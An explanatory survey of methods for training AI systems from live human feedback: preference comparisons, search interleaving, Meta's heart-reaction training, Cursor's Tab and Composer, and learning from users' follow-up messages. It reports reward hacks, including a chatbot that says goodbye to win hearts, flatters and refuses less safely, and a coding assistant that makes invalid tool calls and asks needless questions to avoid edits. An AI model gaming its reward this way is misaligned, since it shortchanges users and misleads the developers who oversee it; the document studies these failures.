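Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, not their zero point. Adding 1 to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but in a task that can end early it would reward the agent for continuing, much as surplus praise did in the earlier experiments. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks because an ending would have revealed information about the goal. Removing them also prevented the looping problem.

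To save human effort, the system trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and had people compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This is a crude way to choose pairs, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

Contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips, and each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots learned nearly as well as they did from the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. The method also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward function. The researchers made the 900 comparisons for this task themselves, in under an hour.

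Comparing more than two behaviours at a time can make each minute of feedback more useful. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts compared groups of behaviours on screen, which produced a better policy than comparing pairs in seven of ten sessions of equal length. The participants were experts, so the result may not hold for ordinary users.

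In the experiment that matters most for live feedback, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the goal, and maximising that part led to strange behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. This is probably because clips from early in training show many lost points and few good attacks.

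In this test, a program supplied the comparisons using the game's true score, so human error can't explain the rallies. The early labels were accurate, but they covered behaviour that the agent soon left behind. Collecting more comparisons from the same early agent might not have helped much, because the reward model needed judgments of what the improved agent was doing. This is the main argument for collecting new feedback as the policy changes.

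### Turning live scores into comparisons

A person watching a single agent live has no second clip to compare, so Ji and Chen's method, Pref-GUIDE, builds comparisons from ordinary scores. It uses the recorded ratings of the 50 people in the GUIDE study, with the aim of learning a better reward model for use after the person has left.

Ji and Chen matched moments of nearly identical behaviour at least 100 time steps apart to show how inconsistent one person's ratings can be. The mismatch in ratings was clearer in the two maze games than in bowling. They attribute it to changing expectations, as people praise an agent for exploring at first and later want it to go for the treasure. Their plots show the inconsistency, but they don't reveal whether it comes from a shifting standard or from noise. A rater may also remember something that a clip of three images doesn't show, such as that the agent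 has already searched this corner.

A model trained only to predict scores can be misled when a rater's standards shift. Suppose a rater gives 0.6 for exploring and 0.2 for standing still in the first minute, but has become stricter by the ninth minute and gives 0 and −0.4 respectively. The rater prefers exploring by 0.4 both times. But if the agent does 90% of its standing still early and 90% of its exploring late, standing still averages 0.14 and exploring only 0.06, so the model learns to rank standing still above exploring.

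To avoid this, Pref-GUIDE takes a window of ten consecutive ratings, which covers five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. The behaviour with the higher rating wins each pair, but ratings that differ by less than 5% of the full range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1) count as a tie. The window then moves along by one rating and the process repeats. Pref-GUIDE trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on the resulting pairs. Removing either the window or the tie margin made the agents perform worse.

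The 45 pairs aren't 45 independent judgments, since they all come from the same ten ratings. The method also discards any information in the difference between ratings at minute one and minute nine, and some of that difference may be genuine.

A second version adds voting. Each of the 50 people's reward models votes on every pair, and the share of votes for one behaviour becomes the label. If 35 models favour that behaviour, the label is 0.7. A final reward model then trains on these labels.

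With the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, the version without voting beat GUIDE in bowling, the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. With all 50 people, it fell slightly below GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Comparisons can correct for a rater's shifting standard, but not for ratings that carry little information. The voting version did best overall and performed about equally well with either group. In the two maze games, it beat a detailed reward that experts had designed by hand.

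However, voting had an advantage over GUIDE because each agent benefited from 50 people's ratings instead of one person's. A fairer comparison is with a single model trained on everybody's pooled data. That model did well in bowling but did worse than voting in the maze games, where people's labels conflicted more. These raters shared a goal, so the differences that voting removed were probably mostly mistakes, but if users wanted different things, voting would override the minority.

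### Live comparisons in search engines

Few people looking for a scientific paper rate the results, but they do click on them. A click is hard to interpret on its own because people tend to click on results near the top, whether or not they are relevant. Search engineers get around this by making each click a choice between two rankings.

The technique is called interleaving. In its team-draft form, two ranking methods take turns adding their highest-ranked remaining result to one list, like captains picking teams, and a coin toss decides which method picks first in each round. The user sees an ordinary page of results. Each click counts for the method that picked that result, and the method with more clicks wins.

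In *How does clickthrough data reflect retrieval quality?*, Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008) compared two forms of interleaving with eight absolute measures on the search engine of arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. The absolute measures included the number of clicks, how often people reworded their query and how often they abandoned the results. None of the eight reliably reflected the quality of the results at the sample sizes available, while both forms of interleaving were accurate and consistent. A site with far more traffic might find the absolute measures useful, but it would need more users to learn the same thing than it would with interleaving.

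*Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) attributes part of interleaving's advantage over A/B testing to people who leave once they have found what they need. Suppose method A ranks the right paper first and method B ranks it third. In an A/B test, users in both groups may click once and leave, so the click counts are equal. In an interleaved list, A always adds the right paper before B would, so A gets credit for the click.

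Interleaving can also miss real differences. Suppose method A ranks three papers 1, 2, 3 and method B ranks them 2, 3, 1, and only paper 3 is relevant. B is better because it places paper 3 higher. But in the first round A picks paper 1 and B picks paper 2, and a coin toss decides which of them adds paper 3, so the two methods tie on average. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) proves that each of three standard interleaving methods can favour the wrong ranking on average, for certain rankings when users have a certain tendency to click near the top. The error may be small enough to accept given how efficient interleaving is.

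An engine with many possible ranking methods also has to decide which ones to compare, while real users put up with the results. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, formalised this. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and in the classic problem a gambler learns which machine pays best by playing them. In the dueling version, the learner never sees a payoff, only which of two options won. Its cost, called regret, is

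$$\Delta_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \epsilon(w^*, w_t) + \epsilon(w^*, w'_t) \right], \qquad \epsilon(a,b) = P(a \succ b) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $w_t$ and $w'_t$ are the two methods used for query $t$ and $w^*$ is the best one. If 60% of users would prefer the best method to each of the two, that query adds 0.2.

Their algorithm represents a ranking method as a list of weights. For each query, it makes a copy with the weights nudged in a random direction and interleaves the two rankings. If the copy wins, the weights move a little in that direction, and otherwise they stay the same. Under some smoothness conditions, the total regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, so the average per query shrinks towards zero, but halving the bound on that average takes 16 times as many queries. Their tests used simulated users whose preferences followed a formula.

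The proof also requires a scale like Bradley–Terry's, independent comparisons and users who don't change. After finding that real users violated the first requirement, Yue and Joachims relaxed it in 2011 with an algorithm that compares each method with other methods chosen at random and drops the weakest. This algorithm still needs one method that beats every other. *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* (2021) notes that such a method may not exist, in which case it is not obvious what regret should measure.

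Interleaving works because two rankings can be merged into one list, so users compare them without extra work. Two chatbot replies can't be merged this way, so a company can either show both, which doubles the reading, or show one and try to interpret the user's reaction.

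## Turning reactions and usage data from live products into rewards

To learn from users' reactions to single replies, a company has to choose which behaviour to count, log it, correct for skew in the log, turn the data into a reward, update the model, and test the new version before releasing it. Few companies publish how they do this, but Meta and Cursor have. Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot on users' heart emoji reactions, and Cursor trains its coding models on what programmers do with the code they suggest.

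### Choosing a signal

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to attach a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on these hearts because they wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and connected with long-term satisfaction. They measured long-term satisfaction by retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first trying the chatbot.

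A regression compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down as predictors of whether a user stayed, controlling for factors including how many prompts the user sent on the first day. When a user's rate of hearts on that day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in the rate of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds of staying, and in the rate of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These effects are small. If 30% of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to 31.6%. They are also only correlations. People who enjoy chatting to a bot may both send hearts and come back, in which case getting more hearts from them wouldn't keep them longer.

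A single charming reply is less likely to raise retention than to earn a heart reaction, which makes retention a useful measure. But retention data arrives late and depends on many replies, so it is hard to use as a reward for any one of them. Retention is also an imperfect proxy for how helpful the replies were, because people come back out of habit or because their employer pays for the product, and someone whose problem the chatbot solved for good may never need it again.

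There may be no single best signal. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through manual tasks, and found no logged behaviour that correlated strongly with the ratings. Finishing a task was a fairly good sign, since users who did so gave an average of 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.05 from users who never started one. Three annotators also read the transcripts and guessed the users' ratings. Their guesses correlated well with one another (0.70) but poorly with the actual ratings (0.24).

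### The few users who respond

Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on 0.6% of replies from a coding assistant at Google. Poor design partly explains these low rates. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a study with eBay, found that feedback tools are often hard to find, use unclear terms and are designed with little attention to what users get out of responding. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier evidence that frequent requests for feedback can make users less satisfied, and explores mouse movements and gaze as alternatives.

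Collecting more ratings doesn't help if the people who leave them don't represent all users. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports that only 34% of ratings for a deployed system were positive, although an estimated 83% of its answers were satisfactory. Different response rates can easily produce a gap that large. Suppose 8,300 of 10,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them leave a rating, while 9.5% of the 1,700 dissatisfied users do. The company then gets 83 positive ratings and about 162 negative ones, so about 34% are positive.

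One correction is to sort conversations by topic and weight each topic by its share of all conversations, not by its share of ratings. This works if, within each topic, a person's decision to leave a rating doesn't depend on how good the answer was. If dissatisfied users are more likely to leave ratings even within a topic, the log isn't enough to determine the quality of the answers. It contains two counts, of positive and negative ratings, but there are three unknowns: the quality of the answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. In simulations, Morandi and Viswanathan got within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality when they supplied rough prior estimates of the response rates. Without those estimates, similar methods missed by 22 to 33 points. A company could get such estimates by surveying randomly chosen users, if most of them answer.

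### Correcting for what users saw

Clicks are far more plentiful than ratings, but users tend to click results near the top of a page, so a learner that treats clicks as a direct measure of preference will keep promoting the results already ranked there.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, correct for this by weighting each click. In their simplest model, people click on a result if they see it and find it relevant, so

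$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{relevant})$$

The chance of being seen is the result's propensity, and dividing by it is called inverse-propensity weighting. Suppose everyone sees result A, and it gets 10 clicks per 100 searches. Result B is further down, where only 20% of people see it, and it gets 4. The corrected figures are

$$\frac{10}{1.0} = 10 \quad\text{for A}, \qquad \frac{4}{0.2} = 20 \quad\text{for B}$$

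About 20 people saw B, and 4 of them clicked. So B is relevant to twice as many people as A, although it gets fewer than half as many clicks.

The correction depends on knowing the propensities. If 50% of people actually saw B, its corrected figure would be only 8, and A would be the better result. Joachims and colleagues estimate propensities with a small experiment that randomly swaps results between the top and lower ranks. Because the same results appear in both places, any difference in clicks comes from the position.

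The correction also increases the noise, because each click on B counts five times, including accidental ones. With 100 searches, the standard error of B's corrected figure is about 10, so its lead over A could easily be luck. With 10,000 searches, the standard error falls to about 1.

Finally, every relevant result needs some chance of being seen, because weighting the clicks can't make up for results that users had no chance to click. A chatbot that shows one reply instead of a ranked list has the same problem with replies it never gives, so live training needs some randomness in what the model does.

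### Training a model to predict hearts

To turn hearts into a reward, Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples. Each contained a reply, the conversation leading up to it and a label, which was 1 if the user had sent a heart and 0 otherwise. With only one heart per thousand messages, a random sample would have been almost all zeros, so they added replies that had received hearts until these made up 10% of the examples.

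This makes the model overestimate the chance of a heart, but by a predictable amount. The odds of a heart rise from 1 in 999 to 1 in 9, which multiplies them by 111. In log-odds, the scale on which such a classifier adds up its evidence, the shift is

$$\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} - \ln\frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx -2.20 + 6.91 = 4.71$$

If the extra hearts are a random sample of all hearts, every message gets the same shift, so the ranking of replies doesn't change. But when the model predicts a 50% chance of a heart, the actual chance is about 0.9%.

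The zeros are a bigger problem, because most of them come from people who never send hearts, whatever they think of the reply. The model therefore predicts the chance that someone likes a reply multiplied by the chance that they send a heart when they like one. When the model compares two replies to the same message, the second factor cancels out if it depends only on the user and the subject, but not if something in the reply itself prompts people to react.

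Given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the first higher 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on their replies to 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rates when those versions went live, so the model is a good way to predict hearts before a release. But nobody had trained those versions to get hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how well the score predicts hearts once a policy is trained to raise it. The model was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

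### What training on hearts changed

Han and colleagues then trained three variants of the chatbot from the same starting model. For each prompt, the policy generated four replies, a reward model picked the best, and training made that one more likely, with a KL penalty for drifting too far. Besides the heart model, they used two reward models built from experts' labels, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). The variants differed only in the weight on hearts.

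| Variant | Weight on hearts | Change in live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The heart rates come from an A/B test with a million prompts per variant. At a baseline of 0.1%, that is about 1,000 hearts, so the moderate variant gained about 97 and the aggressive one 280. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to about 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent, whereas Meta randomised users, some of whom send many prompts. The larger gain is much more certain. The published results don't show whether retention rose, although Meta chose the signal partly for its link to retention.

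Most of the extra hearts probably came from a change of tone. The variants trained on hearts were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their replies were about as long as before. The largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where people had sent many of the original hearts.

Helpfulness fell even though hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated. Han and colleagues attribute this to a limited capacity for optimisation, so the more training optimises for hearts, the less it optimises for anything else. Safety got worse because users rarely send a heart when the chatbot refuses a request, even rightly, so the heart model scored valid refusals poorly. Removing unsafe examples from the heart model's training data barely helped. The aggressive variant was no less safe than the moderate one, so the damage to safety didn't grow steadily with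 the weight on hearts.

The use of "bye" increased because people often send a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, so the policy learned to say goodbye. When one user greeted the chatbot, a heart-trained variant replied that it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained variants also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the aggressive variant sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when the user's messages were unclear.

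This is reward hacking, but it can't account for much of the 28% gain. Even if adding "bye" really doubled the chance of a heart, putting it in an extra 2.1% of messages would raise the number of hearts by only about 2%. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, so that a goodbye would raise the reward only where it made sense.

A later team at Meta decided against training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict thumbs-up reactions and whether the user would continue the conversation, and found several biases. Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the thumbs-up models scored long answers above useful questions. Reactions also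 clustered at the end of conversations, where flattery is common, which reminded the team of the sycophancy OpenAI had reported in ChatGPT after a GPT-4o update. Some activities, such as romantic role-play, had a different share of positive reactions from others, so a model could predict reactions from the activity rather than the quality of the reply. The team used annotators' comparisons as the main reward, and user signals only to help select training examples.

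### Cursor Tab: calculating a reward directly

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, doesn't need a reward model because programmers give each suggestion a clear response by accepting it or not. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and for each one it can also show nothing.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward with a simple version that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

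$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive when $p$ is above 25%, so the best policy shows a suggestion only if it is at least that likely to be accepted. In general, if acceptance adds $a$ to the reward and rejection subtracts $b$, the threshold is $b/(a+b)$. The designers thus set the penalty for an interruption, and the programmers' responses determine which suggestions are worth showing. The actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

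The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement is that the model interrupts programmers less often with suggestions they reject. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of about 30% for a similar product from JetBrains. At that rate, programmers would have accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70. The new model would make 79 suggestions instead, and programmers would accept about 30 and reject 49.

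Acceptance is still an imperfect sign of quality because programmers often accept a suggestion first and check it later. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that programmers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted many before, and if it came after a longer pause between suggestions.

### Composer's five-hour cycle and its reward hacks

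Composer, Cursor's coding assistant, writes longer edits and can run commands. Jackson and colleagues described its training in March 2026. Each five-hour cycle uses billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version. A new version goes to users only if it doesn't perform much worse than the current one on a set of automated tests.

The speed keeps the training data on-policy, and Meta's character model gives some evidence of how much fresh data helps. Nie and colleagues trained one model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, a measure of how much active users engaged was 10.6% higher with the first model than with the second. Their reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 correctly predicted only 57% of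 a batch from October, while one also trained on October's data predicted 72%.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest and were reported without margins of error, and the shorter delay may by itself have improved users' reactions. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5, so the figures describe an older model.

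Live training also produced two reward hacks. The first involved tool calls, the instructions by which the assistant reads files or runs commands. Cursor discarded examples with invalid calls, so those calls never earned negative rewards, while failed attempts at hard tasks did. Because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, making failed attempts less likely made other actions more likely, including invalid calls. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it would probably have failed. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

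In the second hack, Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't be penalised for code it never wrote. Asking a question was like Tab's option of showing nothing, which is a good choice when the model has little idea what the programmer wants. But Composer's reward did nothing to discourage questions as they became more frequent, and the rate of editing would have kept falling sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. Meta's heart-trained chatbot had the opposite problem and asked too few questions, because users seldom reward a question with a heart.

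### Whether real users expose reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that hacks the reward simply gets a higher score, but real users have work to do and will react badly, so each hack shows developers a problem to fix. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That is true by definition, but it is uncertain whether the reward does capture what users want.

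The argument works for faults that users notice and that affect the signal. A programmer who asks for an edit and gets a third clarifying question will notice. Even so, the reward had not corrected that hack in Composer, and Cursor discovered it by monitoring how often Composer made edits. At Meta, the variant with the most obvious hack, repeated goodbyes, also received the most hearts. Researchers found the hack by reading the replies.

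Faults in code can be much harder to see. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that AI agents proposed to tidy up existing code. Developers merged 73.5% of them, including many that triggered new warnings from an automated code checker. Some merged changes had possible security flaws but no visible discussion of security. This shows that acceptance is weak evidence that a change has no faults. The code may not have become worse overall, since many of the changes also removed old warnings and a warning isn't always a real fault.

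Careful users catch more flaws. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. But these developers were experienced, and *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a thorough review of all AI-generated code as unlikely, given its volume. It also describes a security flaw that GitHub's Copilot assistant introduced into a public project and that developers removed only later. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so if a flaw is found weeks later, training may already have rewarded the flawed edit.

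Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as assistants take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. Judging finished work should expose more of the faults that appear when the program runs, but not necessarily those that appear only under attack or when another programmer changes the code.

### Testing new versions on users who adapt

An A/B test assigns users at random, but their behaviour can still change during the test. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that what people ask depends on the replies they have had before. Suppose a new version is better only at drawing charts. Users who learned that the old version couldn't draw them have stopped asking, so at first the test shows no improvement. Later, users with the new version may ask for more charts, and then the two groups are no longer giving the models the same tasks. Analysts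 often ignore the first few days of data to avoid temporary novelty effects, but this can make this mismatch worse. Testing both versions on a fixed set of prompts avoids the mismatch but doesn't capture users' reactions.

Longer tests can also measure outcomes that matter more than a click. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and updates its model every day using clicks as the reward. In a ten-day test, the daily updates raised the click rate. In a 30-day test of the whole system, orders from its suggestions rose 10.3% and the number of users who came back within a week rose 3.7%. This is better evidence than clicks alone, but it doesn't show how much of the retention gain came from the daily updates.

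Some products can use an outcome, such as a purchase, as feedback. *SalesLoop* (2026) reports a 160-day test of a system that decides which potential customers sales staff should contact first and learns from who eventually buys. Sales rose by 4.7% in one Chinese province, a barely statistically significant result, and by 8.7% in another, where the evidence was much stronger. People are unlikely to buy something just to be polite, but a purchase takes longer to arrive than a heart reaction and doesn't show whether the buyer was later happy with it.

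## Learning from what users write next

A written reply such as "You forgot to import json" tells a model both that its answer was wrong and how to fix it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much this detail helps. They planted faults in good answers to hard coding, maths and logic questions, then had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, revise each answer. Without feedback, it fixed 49% of the faults. The rate rose to 60% when a simulated user wrote only that the answer was wrong, to 66% when the user named the problem, and to 81% when the user explained how to fix it.

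Users complain about an answer without being asked for feedback, because they want a better one. But nobody labels these replies as feedback, so a learner has to distinguish complaints from new questions before it can use either.

### Finding feedback in conversations

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that used a classifier to estimate from each message how satisfied the user was. If the user seemed satisfied, their message became a training example for the bot to imitate. If not, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said instead, and later training taught it to predict the answer. About half the answers were lines the bot could have used word for word. The others were suggestions, instructions or lists of options.

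On average, 20,000 of these corrections helped about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users. Adding 60,000 of each to a bot's original 20,000 examples of human conversation raised its accuracy at picking the right reply from 20 candidates from 30.3% to 39.7%. A bot that started with 131,000 examples gained only 1.6 percentage points. Corrections helped slightly more when the researchers retrained the bot halfway through collecting them, so that later corrections addressed its current mistakes. However, the users were paid crowdworkers, and real customers might have less patience with a bot that keeps asking for help.

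Later work looked for feedback that users gave without being asked. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read 223 conversations between people and chatbots. Using five categories of feedback, they found 101 pieces of it in 77 of the conversations.

| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
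| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without a fix | "You're wrong" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Gives praise or thanks | "Thank you" | 9 |

Praise is rare, probably because a correction can get the user a better answer and a thank-you can't.

Extracting feedback automatically was harder. A language model marked 134 passages in the same conversations, but only 58 matched what the human reader had found. Some mismatches were debatable. One user asked how the assistant worked and then whether they could make one on their own computer, which could be a new question or a request for something missing from the first answer. The method still produced about 174,000 examples from a million conversations. An annotator preferred models trained on the positive examples to the original models in 69% to 82% of comparisons.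 But the original models had no training as chat assistants, so training on almost any reasonable conversations might have improved them.

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned users' complaints into the preference pairs that standard training methods need. They had GPT-4 check each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision. When a user was dissatisfied, GPT-4 summarised what they seemed to want and wrote a new reply to match. Each pair marked the new reply as preferred and the original as rejected. This gave 20,281 pairs, but the users never saw the preferred replies, which are only GPT-4's guesses at what would have satisfied them.

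Estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on who labels the conversations. Shi and colleagues found feedback in 12.8% of the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and classed the user's second message as feedback in 30 of them. Their sample was small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. They evidently counted many follow-up requests that GPT-4 had not.

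### Self-distillation from the user's reply

The two extraction methods from 2024 convert the user's message into a label or a rewritten answer before training. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* skips that step. A model can often correct its answer once it has read the user's complaint, so the model with the complaint in its context can be used to train the same model without it. This is why the researchers call the method self-distillation.

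1. The model gives a reply $y$ to a conversation $x$.
2. The user writes a next message, $o$.
3. The model receives the original conversation again, with $o$ added as a hint. It doesn't write a new reply, but computes how probable each token of its old reply is, given the hint.
4. The advantage of each token $y_i$ is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with the hint and its probability without it:

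$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

5. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely when there is no hint, and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for only YES or NO. Suppose YES had a probability of 0.70 without the complaint and 0.75 with it. Its advantage is $\ln(0.75/0.70) \approx 0.07$, so training hardly changes it. If the probability of the comma after YES drops from 0.60 to 0.03, its advantage is $\ln(0.03/0.60) \approx -3.0$, so training strongly discourages continuing past YES. The word "wet" would get an advantage near zero, because it is the obvious next word after "water is" with or without the complaint. A thumbs-down for the whole reply would also have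 counted against the correct YES.

Irrelevant messages did little harm in the examples the researchers inspected. When a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4, the probabilities barely changed, so there was almost nothing to learn.

The main experiment used 14,000 of the WildFeedback conversations, which contain about 50,000 replies with a follow-up message. These are the results for two of the four models.

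| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

Only the smaller model's maths and coding score fell by more than 0.1 points. The other two models, from the Olmo family, improved by less than two points on any test. Older OpenAI models had written the replies in the data, so this was not on-policy training. The gains did not come from copying those replies, since ordinary training to imitate them halved Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score. Qwen3-8B gained less when trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead of the WildFeedback selection, and its maths and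 coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

The researchers also offer a theoretical reason to expect improvement, which is that the method implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward. This requires two assumptions that they describe as idealised. First, users choose their next message according to the reward it brings them, so that $p(o \mid x,y) \propto p(o \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y,o)}$. Second, the model uses the hint exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, so that the ratio of its probabilities for the whole reply equals $p(o \mid x,y)/p(o \mid x)$. Averaged over the messages the user might send, the advantage of a reply is then

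$$r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities of the user's possible messages add up to 1.

Real users and real models fit these assumptions only loosely. The argument also has a gap, because $Z$ depends on the reply. Suppose a better reply adds 1 to the reward of every message the user might send next. Then $r$ and $\log Z$ both rise by 1, and the advantage stays the same. So even if both assumptions hold, the reply with the highest advantage may not have the highest reward, and the case for the method depends on its benchmark results.

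### The dispute over noise

Liu and colleagues doubt that such feedback is much use for training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, once from the user's request alone and once with the old answer and the complaint as well. A reward model scored the version informed by the complaint higher only 19% of the time when given the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint.

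Training on the rewrites gave mixed results. With WildChat data, the model Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on a benchmark of short questions after training on the informed rewrites and 6.38 after training on the others. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it scored 26.0 before training, 23.4 after training on the informed rewrites, and 28.0 after training on the others. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that WildBench requests are already clear, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Praise can also mislead, because some users praised a model for harmful answers it should have refused, and a polite user may say thank you for work that failed.

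In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful and that the evaluations don't detect this. Their comparison is cleaner in one respect than the earlier study's, because both of their revisions start from the same flawed answer. In the earlier study, only the version informed by the complaint was written with the weak old answer in view, which may have held it back. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how often each revision fixed the fault, using planted faults and real complaints.

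| Faults | Reviser | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 77.9% | 42.7% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 70% |
| Real | Qwen3-8B | 53% | 26% |

(For Qwen3-8B on planted faults, the paper's tables give 80.8% and 49.2% instead, a similar gap.)

They then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose the better of the two revisions without reading the complaint. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of real answers, it chose the one made without feedback 55% of the time and the one made with feedback 33%, with the rest ties. Even when only the revision with feedback had repaired the fault, the judge preferred it in just 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. On planted faults, those figures rose to 55% for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen3-8B.

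One likely reason is that revisions made without feedback changed the tone and formatting more and the substance less, and the judge seemed to rate that higher. Another is that a judge tends to miss faults that a similar model can't find without help. For example, one type of planted fault removes the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command deletes every account. An answer with this fault can still look better than a plainer one that works.

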